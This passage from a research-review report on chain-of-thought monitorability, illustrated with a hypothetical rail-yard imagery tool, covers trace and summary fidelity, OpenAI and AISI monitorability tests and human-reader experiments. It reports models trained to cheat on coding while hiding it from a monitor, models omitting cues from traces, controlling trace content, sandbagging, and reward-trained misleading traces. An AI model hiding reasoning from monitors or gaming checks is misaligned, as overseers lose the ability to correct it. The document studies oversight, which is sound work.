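For each question x, the model generates n pairs, each consisting of a trace z and an answer o. The score for pair i is

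rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. The first term in the brackets measures how likely the answer is after its own trace. The second measures how likely it is, on average, after all n traces.

Suppose the rail-yard tool runs four times, and its answer consists only of the rating. In the first run it answers "probable military transport". That rating has a probability of 0.9 after the first and second traces and 0.1 after the third and fourth, an average of 0.5. The score before dividing by length is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the rating had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the score would be zero, because the traces would not help a reader tell one run's rating from another's.

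The researchers tested the method on a small model that they had trained to cheat on coding tasks while hiding this from a monitor. Before the extra training, the monitor, which read only the traces, caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward it caught 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers didn't limit how far the answers could drift from the original model's, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

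This result is promising for someone who can read traces, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating. It would help the rail-yard reviewer less, because the reward for informative traces acts only on the trace, and a separate penalty discourages changes in how the answer follows from it. The justification could therefore still omit the note. The score can also miss the note's influence if the note pushes the tool to the same rating in every run. The ratings then don't differ, so the traces can't help to predict differences between them, whether or not they mention the note.

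### How well summaries match traces

There is far less evidence about summaries. To check one, a researcher needs the trace it describes, and the companies whose summaries matter most withhold their traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) compared summaries with hidden traces and found that the traces were more detailed. One summary made a check of an already known answer look like its derivation, and another covered only the end of the reasoning. These few examples can't show how often summaries leave out something a reviewer needs.

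Other research doesn't settle the question. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may omit parts of the trace or add to it, but they leave studying this to future work. The planted-cue tests of closed models had no traces to compare with the summaries.

The companies are in a much better position to test this, since they hold both texts. But OpenAI's monitoring tests for GPT-5.6 compared monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions and answers, or everything together. None saw just the answer and a summary, as a customer does.

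Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about how well outsiders could monitor their models' reasoning. They chose five indicators from a list of 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the traces and details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the traces
- how faithful the traces are
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system
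- how much the traces improve monitoring compared with actions alone.

None of the three companies had reported on all five indicators, though each indicator had been reported on by at least one of them. None of the indicators measures whether a summary matches its trace, so a company could meet the whole standard without its customers knowing how much of the trace reached them. The framework leaves out the text that most users see, which is understandable because it is mainly about detecting dangerous behaviour, where the monitor reads the raw trace.

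A basic test would not be hard to run on an open-weight model. The operator could plant cues, select the traces that mention them, pass those traces to the summarizer and count how many summaries still mention the cue. In the invented figures for the rail-yard tool, 48 traces and 20 summaries mentioned the note. If all 20 summaries came from those 48 traces, the summarizer kept 42% of the mentions.

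Young's data give a rough idea of how good a summarizer would need to be. The traces mention the cue in 87.8% of cases and the answers alone in 32.8%, so a summarizer that added no mentions of its own would have to keep about 37% of those in the traces to match the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, whose influenced answers never mentioned the cue, even a poor summary would be an improvement. For Qwen3.5-27B, whose answers usually mentioned it, the summarizer would have to keep most of the mentions.

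The test should also check what the summarizer adds or changes. A summary might mention the note even though the model rejected it in the trace, or turn "it's undetermined" into "the evidence favours a military transport". Counting mentions would miss both. A person could compare a sample of summaries with their traces and record whether each summary kept the provisional verdict, the doubts and the reason for the final choice.

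Operators who follow OpenAI's advice to show gpt-oss users only summaries will need their own summarizer, and could test it this way before relying on it. The result would apply only to that summarizer and that kind of material, not to the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google produce for their closed models. Only those companies, or outsiders with access to the traces, can check those summaries properly.

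Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would reveal this gap. Under it, anyone who makes a claim about monitoring a model would state which text they examined and label each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. If the rail-yard tool displayed a summary that nobody had compared with the trace, its documentation would have to label the step from trace to summary as assumed.

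## Measurements across successive models

Even a careful test of the rail-yard tool's traces applies only to the model the tool runs on, and AI companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have therefore tested successive models in similar ways. OpenAI's models did well in tests the company published in December 2025, but by the end of 2026 both organisations were reporting a decline.

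### How OpenAI scores a trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each one, a second language model acts as a monitor. It reads some of what the tested model wrote and predicts something about that model's behaviour. There are three types of evaluation:

- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the input, such as adding the analyst's note, and the monitor looks for evidence that this changed the behaviour.
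- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- In outcome-property evaluations, researchers can check some property of the output directly, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the hit rate by the rate of correct clearances, as Xiong and colleagues did. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 ratings that rest on a note and clears 90 of 100 that don't, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every rating scores zero because its rate of correct clearances is zero.

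Intervention evaluations need an extra step because nobody can see which runs the change influenced. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the behaviour appears in a share p₁ of the first set and p₀ of the second, the effect is p₁ − p₀. OpenAI originally dropped only the questions where the effect was zero or negative.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that that rule was too lenient. When a change has no effect, about half of the questions still show a positive difference by chance, and the monitor loses marks for missing an influence that doesn't exist. One of OpenAI's own results had this problem. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the score seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, but the model had mostly stopped responding to the change.

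OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is clear and calculates the score from the rest. If "probable military transport" appeared in 12 of 18 runs with the note and 5 of 18 without it, the effect would count as clear, but 9 and 6 would be too close. Under the new rule, too few questions remained after about step 600 to report a score. Comparing old and new models raises the same problem, because a newer model that follows fewer cues leaves less for the monitor to detect.

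### Results up to GPT-5

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that read only the actions and final outputs. Monitors without the trace are in roughly the position of a reviewer who has only the final justification. OpenAI did not test a monitor that read a summary.

OpenAI judged most frontier reasoning models of the time "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The clearest exception was the very low scores on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to please or agree with its user. The rail-yard case raises a similar concern because the tool defers to a colleague's opinion. Reveal rates were also low in some planted-cue experiments where the cue was a professor's opinion.

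OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so an operator who lowers the reasoning effort to save money or time may get less informative traces. Anthropic had found that traces omitting a cue were longer than those acknowledging it. Both results can be true because Anthropic compared individual traces, while OpenAI compared models at different reasoning-effort settings.

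Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Scores rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level, much as they did in the smaller experiments by Anthropic and by Xiong and colleagues. OpenAI warned that it had examined only two runs and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models that varied about a hundredfold in the compute used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the trace. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes extra computation and slightly reduces capability,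 which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence for this is weak because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium model didn't fit the trend.

OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?", with the original trace still in the input. This helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the new answer and not the new trace. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". So if the rail-yard reviewer asks the tool about the note, the company may learn more from the exchange than the reviewer does.

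### The drop with GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, OpenAI released much of its test suite and promised to publish results with future frontier reasoning models. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the card as reporting that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra often writes shorter traces that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that trace monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy "that has no good substitute now".

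In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also says it has seen no evidence of the model hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Evidence missing from the trace is the more immediate problem, and it affects everyone who relies on the trace, including people who read a summary of it.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Two months later, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of what drives the decline. As well as monitorability scores, they studied two related abilities: how well a model solves problems without a written trace, and how much it can control what its trace contains.

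The first ability improves with pretraining. Developers measure pretraining progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture add to this. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second ability, control over the trace. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

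In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on 5 December, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are correlated, and urges all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link holds, a company's traces could become less informative simply because its models had become better at predicting text, even if the company followed the usual advice never to reward or punish a trace.

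Researchers often use a time horizon to measure how well a model can reason without writing out its steps. They give the model tasks, tell it to answer immediately, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of 20 minutes doesn't measure how long the model takes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how rough such figures can be. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. For Astra, the standard method gave 2.5 hours on short-answer tasks, but the model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to fit a curve. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, with a score of zero on each, cut the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy cut it to 9 minutes. The researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

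The raw scores are firmer evidence. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 55% for Astra. The gain on Sudoku was much smaller, from 25% to 31%.

AISI has found a similar change in its own pre-release tests of models. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might degrade, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these findings for a general audience.

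According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's results, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model AISI had tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

These results weaken the argument that a model must write down any complicated reasoning. This report earlier used a wagon number and a timetable as an example of a clue that the rail-yard tool would need to work through in its trace. One benchmark in the time-horizon tests involves a similar task, a chain of lookups in which each result leads to the next. Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without making an error or writing anything down, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the benchmark. A tool built on Astra could probably connect the truck to the tank factory without writing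 out the steps. It might still write them out, as the models in the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues usually did, but the reviewer would then be relying on the model's habit of doing so.

### Control over what the trace shows

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to do it consistently over traces of tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's measure of models' control over their traces rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

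These tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to, and AISI gives no figures for how often models withhold content in ordinary use. Nobody has told the rail-yard tool to conceal the note, but instructions with an innocent purpose might have the same effect. If the operator tells the tool not to refer to individual analysts, a model with good control over its trace could omit the note from both the trace and the answer.

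### Hidden computation and ordinary traces

A model may be able to reason silently without using its visible text to hide other reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) examined both behaviors in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models short problems to answer immediately, and put meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them.

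Many of the models still did better with filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. In another test, it had to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no worse. Filler made no clear difference when the conditions were more complicated.

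The models had this ability without special training, and the researchers couldn't strengthen it. After reinforcement learning, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B strongly favored certain kinds of filler, but the filler gave it no lasting advantage.

The next experiment used traces with real content. Qwen3-235B received two mathematics questions at once, with rewards designed to make it work on the second question in its reasoning about the first, but it never did so. When a monitor penalised visible work on the second question, the model wrote an empty first trace, and when the reward favoured a short second trace, it padded the first one.

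Baherwani and colleagues did produce misleading traces with a different reward, which they gave a model for answering correctly while leading another model to the wrong answer. The rewarded model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a different answer. A reader would see the correct answer but would probably take the later argument as the model's conclusion.

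In the experiments, ordinary traces showed no sign of a hidden line of reasoning, although the training tests covered only one model. Some of the gains from filler may not come from hidden calculation, because in one setting they remained when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on the question. The rail-yard reviewer is much more likely to face a tool that uses the note without mentioning it than one that encodes the note in a remark about axles.

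Training can also make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues used their method on models whose traces had deteriorated for several different reasons and recovered much of the lost monitorability. The method also improved monitorability on three benchmarks in models whose traces had not deteriorated. The trend in OpenAI's and AISI's results therefore need not be permanent.

### A reader with every advantage

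OpenAI's scores depend on the monitor reading the trace as well as on the trace itself. Monitors generally did better when they were larger or had more time to reason. They also received the whole trace and a specific behaviour to look for. A rail-yard reviewer usually has a summary at most and a few minutes to read it, and may not suspect that an earlier opinion is what matters. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer would notice.

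Guan and colleagues argue that a trace can be incomplete and still fully monitorable. If a model leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, a reader who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. But the reader must already know what was left out. If the missing step depends on a note the reviewer has never seen, the reviewer can't fill in the gap.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a trace on whether a human reader can follow it (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output (coverage). Using a human standard gives a cautious estimate, since a machine may be able to use text that a person can't. The paper deliberately leaves faithfulness to other tests. A clear trace giving the axles, the tarp and the depot as grounds for "probable military transport" could look complete to its reader even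 if it never mentioned the note.

OpenAI adds that each of its evaluations covers one kind of behaviour, that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that results may not apply to real use. An operator moving the rail-yard tool to a new model would learn more by running the old and new models on a sample of the tool's own files, with and without the notes, and checking what each model's output mentions.

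## Experiments on human readers

A mention of the analyst's note in the rail-yard tool's output helps only if the reviewer notices it and sees why it matters. Several experiments have tested how people read such texts, but they used different kinds of text. Li and colleagues warn that researchers often treat raw traces, summaries and explanations for users as interchangeable. Few of these experiments used raw traces, so each result needs to be interpreted in light of what its participants read.

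### Whether people can follow a trace

Anyone who reads a trace as an account of how the model got its answer has to work out which passages led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 easy maths problems and split them into sentences. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model regenerate the later one. They switched off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

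Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences highlighted, and asked which of the four the model had needed to write the target. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the correct sentence. They were correct 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor taking longer made a difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

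In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Many readers would instead pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it includes the distance.

The example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting the restatement probably changed nothing because the model could still find the distance in the question. A sentence will seldom count as an influence if its content appears elsewhere, even if the model used it. The test is therefore stricter than the rail-yard reviewer needs. The reviewer only has to notice that the tool changed its verdict on the image after reading the note, which the trace shows explicitly. But the result is a good reason to distrust more detailed interpretations of a trace, such as how much the depot contributed to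 the rating.

Participants did better with R1's traces (37.8%) than with Qwen's (20.9%, worse than guessing). DeepSeek-AI restyled R1's traces to make them more readable, but the experiment can't show whether that explains the difference. Switching models may therefore also change how badly people misread the traces.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Most reviewers have a simpler decision to make, which is whether to accept the answer. Palod and colleagues compared the texts on this decision in May 2026. Their participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight hard physics, chemistry and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There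 were five groups of 25 people, who saw:

- the AI's answer alone
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's full trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- the answer and a one-sided justification, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, explained why the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

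Like the rail-yard justification, the one-sided justification defends an answer already fixed. It is not quite a final justification, though, because the model that wrote it had not produced the answer and had only the question and the answer to work from.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and people accept right answers at a rate r and wrong answers at a rate w. Then

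false trust = (1 − a)w / ((1 − a)w + ar)

When the AI is right half the time, this reduces to w / (w + r). For the trace, it is 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0), or 41.9%. The last column of the table uses the same acceptance rates for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust, AI right 50% of the time | False trust, AI right 95% of the time |
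|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 4.5% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 3.7% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 4.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 3.5% |

In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. This contradicts their statement that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers at about 54%. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14, so false trust still fell.

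People accepted more than half of the wrong answers both when they saw the trace and when they saw no explanation. A reviewer who reads the trace to catch mistakes may therefore get little help from it, at least on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

Even this is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If those judgments were independent, a rate of 54% would have a standard error of

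√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% margin of about 14 either way. The trace could therefore have made people considerably better or considerably worse at rejecting wrong answers without the experiment showing it. The two-sided explanation's 7-point reduction is also well within the margin. The trace's effect on right answers just exceeds its margin of about 13 points, but the true margins are probably wider, since one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. To detect a 10-point difference reliably, an experiment would need around 390 judgments of wrong answers per group, about four times as many.

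### When the AI is usually right

Few organisations would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust of 5%, and none of the texts in the table lowers this by more than about 1.5 points.

Suppose the rail-yard tool makes 1,000 ratings, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. At the acceptance rates in the table, reviewers who see the trace would accept 27 of the wrong ratings and reject 238 of the right ones. Reviewers who see only the answer would accept the same number of wrong ratings but reject 376 right ones, so the trace's main benefit would be fewer needless rejections.

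This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, which they probably wouldn't. Reviewers who found the tool nearly always right would accept more of its ratings, including more of the wrong ones, and the experiment can't show whether a trace would slow or speed up this change.

The results also varied with how well participants knew the material, though these groups were even smaller. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, and those who also saw a summary 79.2%. An imagery specialist who can rate the truck unaided may likewise gain little from any of the texts. When participants thought they might manage the problem with more time, those with a summary were right 51.8% of the time, close to guessing, and those with a two-sided explanation 64.0%. When participants couldn't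 solve the problem at all, those with the trace did best, at 58.9%.

### Feeling informed

After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For the trace, 56.5% said yes, compared with 64.0% for the summary, 72.4% for the two-sided explanation and 83.0% for the one-sided justification.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote that justification without seeing R1's trace, so the justification contained no information about how R1 had reached its answer. Yet people felt that it informed them best about that process. One would expect this from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. A user survey is therefore a poor way to choose which text to display.

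People's impressions of the text also affected their decisions. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged more of the answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Muddled traces seem to have warned people that an answer might be wrong. When people found a summary unhelpful, they accepted only 25.0% of the answers, but judged just 58.3% correctly. This may be because summarizing removes the confusion that would have alerted the reader, though these figures can't establish that.

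A display of "thinking" can affect trust even if it is unrelated to how the model produced its answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people describe a habit or an upsetting situation to a chatbot. The chatbot displayed a statement about being supportive, a statement about relying on expertise, or nothing for five seconds before giving advice. The instructions for generating the advice were the same in all three conditions. Participants described the chatbot that mentioned expertise as trustworthy and competent, and the one with no visible thinking as less warm and less interested in them. The developer who invented "fake" reasoning to fill empty summaries may therefore have gained some trust from users without giving them any information.

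### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Reviewers often know things that are not in the file. Suppose the rail-yard reviewer has heard that a construction firm is moving machinery through the yard this week. The tool's rating doesn't take this into account, so the reviewer ought to give it less weight.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a situation like this with 752 people acting as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. In every round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning,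 one saw a brief version and one saw a longer version.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who could see its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. The effects are small, at about 4 points of agreement and 2 to 3 points of accuracy, but the sample was large enough that most of them are unlikely to be due to chance. Participants had already committed to their own decision, so the result can't be due to people using the AI's answer in place of a first judgement.

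Chen and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy by comparing each group's accuracy in the two halves. Seeing the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible. Part of the smaller gain may therefore reflect a higher starting point rather than worse decisions in the second half. This objection does not apply to the higher agreement in the second half.

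Chen and colleagues extracted the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and rewrote it in a streamlined form, similar to what commercial chatbots display. The longer version contained three lines of reasoning that all led to the AI's recommendation, and the brief version contained only the first. The results therefore apply more to summaries than to raw traces. A raw trace that included "On the image alone, it's undetermined" might have had a different effect.

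*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer and hardly changed when they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only with the explanation. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, however, explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones.

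*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. A plausible reason is that explanations help when readers can check them. Readers can test each step of a logical argument against the question, but a description of a visual pattern or of a covered load takes more effort to verify. There is also less evidence than the number of publications suggests. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that most studies with human decision-makers focus on trust and reliance, and few measure whether people make better decisions.

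### Errors that readers miss

The fault in the rail-yard justification is what it leaves out, since nothing it says is false. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how well people notice different kinds of error in an explanation. They took step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about a scenario with an image, left some intact, and edited others so that they skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

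| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most of the contradictions and inventions but only 39.4% of the omissions. Even that figure overstates detection, since 15.5% of readers also reported an error where there was none. Errors that readers missed barely reduced their trust. These readers rated their trust at 3.12 on average, compared with 3.23 for intact explanations, while readers who found an error rated theirs at 1.99.

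Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in explanations from six current models, so readers will most often meet the errors they are worst at spotting. But some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case readers were being charitable rather than careless in not flagging them.

The wording of explanations also affected how often readers reported errors. The researchers made some explanations more confident with phrases such as "without doubt" and others more hesitant with words such as "perhaps". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so readers did not sense that they had been less careful. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' concern about summarizers that cut a trace's hedging, since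 a summary could keep every fact and still make readers less likely to notice errors.

Six AI models were tested on the same errors, and omissions were again the hardest to detect. With a general instruction to look for errors, the models detected 31% of the omissions. A prompt that described the types of error raised this to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Nobody has tested whether similar instructions would help people. If they did, a checklist with the question "What in the file does this explanation not mention?" would be easy to add to the rail-yard tool.

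The omissions in this experiment left a gap in the argument that a careful reader could in principle find. The rail-yard justification has no such gap, because the axles, the tarp and the depot are enough to support the conclusion without the note. A reviewer would have to compare the justification with the file to notice that the note was missing, and then suspect that it mattered, which is probably harder than anything Park and colleagues asked their readers to do.

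Longer records of a model's work seem to cause similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants who saw a detailed display of the agent's steps, with intermediate summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

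### Making a trace easier to read

Raw traces are long and repetitive, so readers may struggle partly because of how the traces are presented. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses a second language model to divide a trace into labelled phases, such as the first solution and later checks. Readers see a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original sentences. Eighteen people each read three of R1's traces, one as plain text and two in different visual layouts.

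The layouts helped people understand the model's strategy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the median quality of their descriptions of it rose from 1.0 with plain text to 1.5 with either layout. Of the 18 participants, 17 preferred one of the layouts, and one compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". Participants also reported less effort with the layouts, although they were not significantly faster.

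Better understanding did not lead to better judgments of whether the answer was right. Of the 18 people, 17 judged correctly with plain text, and 17 and 16 did with the two layouts. But the problems were easy to check, which left almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace describes the model's actual process, so a reader could understand a trace very clearly even if it is unfaithful to that process.

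A tool like this might help a good deal with the rail-yard trace. One of its labels marks places where the model rethinks, often with the word "wait". The sentence that introduces the analyst's note begins that way, so a hurried reviewer could go straight to it. The operator would still have to check the labels and summaries, because they come from a second model that can make mistakes.

A more structured format doesn't always help people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems solved in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the step with the error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that stated a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and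 19.2%, yet this was the most common favourite. Participants thought a format that split the problem into smaller questions was best for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgments, so the exact order of the formats is unreliable. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people know which format helps them most.

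The two experiments may be compatible because their texts differed greatly in length. The solutions that Lim and colleagues showed had about four steps, short enough for anyone to read in full, so headings and plans only added material to check. R1's traces are far longer, and readers need help navigating them. An operator could apply both results by using structure to direct the reviewer to the right passage, then showing that passage in the model's original words.

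### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations to remedy misplaced trust. In their experiment, participants who saw these explanations had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also report that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The acceptance rates don't support that last claim. A simple measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is the gap between how often they accept each. The gap was 6 percentage points with the answer alone, 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided justification, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. By this measure, people with the trace did just as well as people with the two-sided explanation, who accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

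Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the tool is right half the time, replacing the trace with a two-sided explanation would prevent about 36 wrong acceptances per 1,000 ratings and cause about 37 needless rejections. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the change would prevent about four wrong acceptances and cause about 69 needless rejections, or roughly 20 for each wrong acceptance prevented. That may be worthwhile if rejecting a rating only means that someone takes a second look at the photograph, and accepting a wrong one could lead to an attack on a civilian truck. It is less worthwhile if every second look delays an urgent decision.

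The opposing arguments can also be too generic. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the solution. A reviewer who sees such doubts beside every rating may soon stop reading them.

A two-sided explanation also can't show what produced the answer, because the model that writes it doesn't have the trace. For the rail-yard truck, it might mention the cement works, the commercial cab and the lack of an escort, all of which the justification leaves out. This would help the reviewer decide whether the rating is right. If that model could read the file, it might also mention the earlier analyst's unexplained verdict, but it would be describing the file, not what happened in the run that produced the rating.

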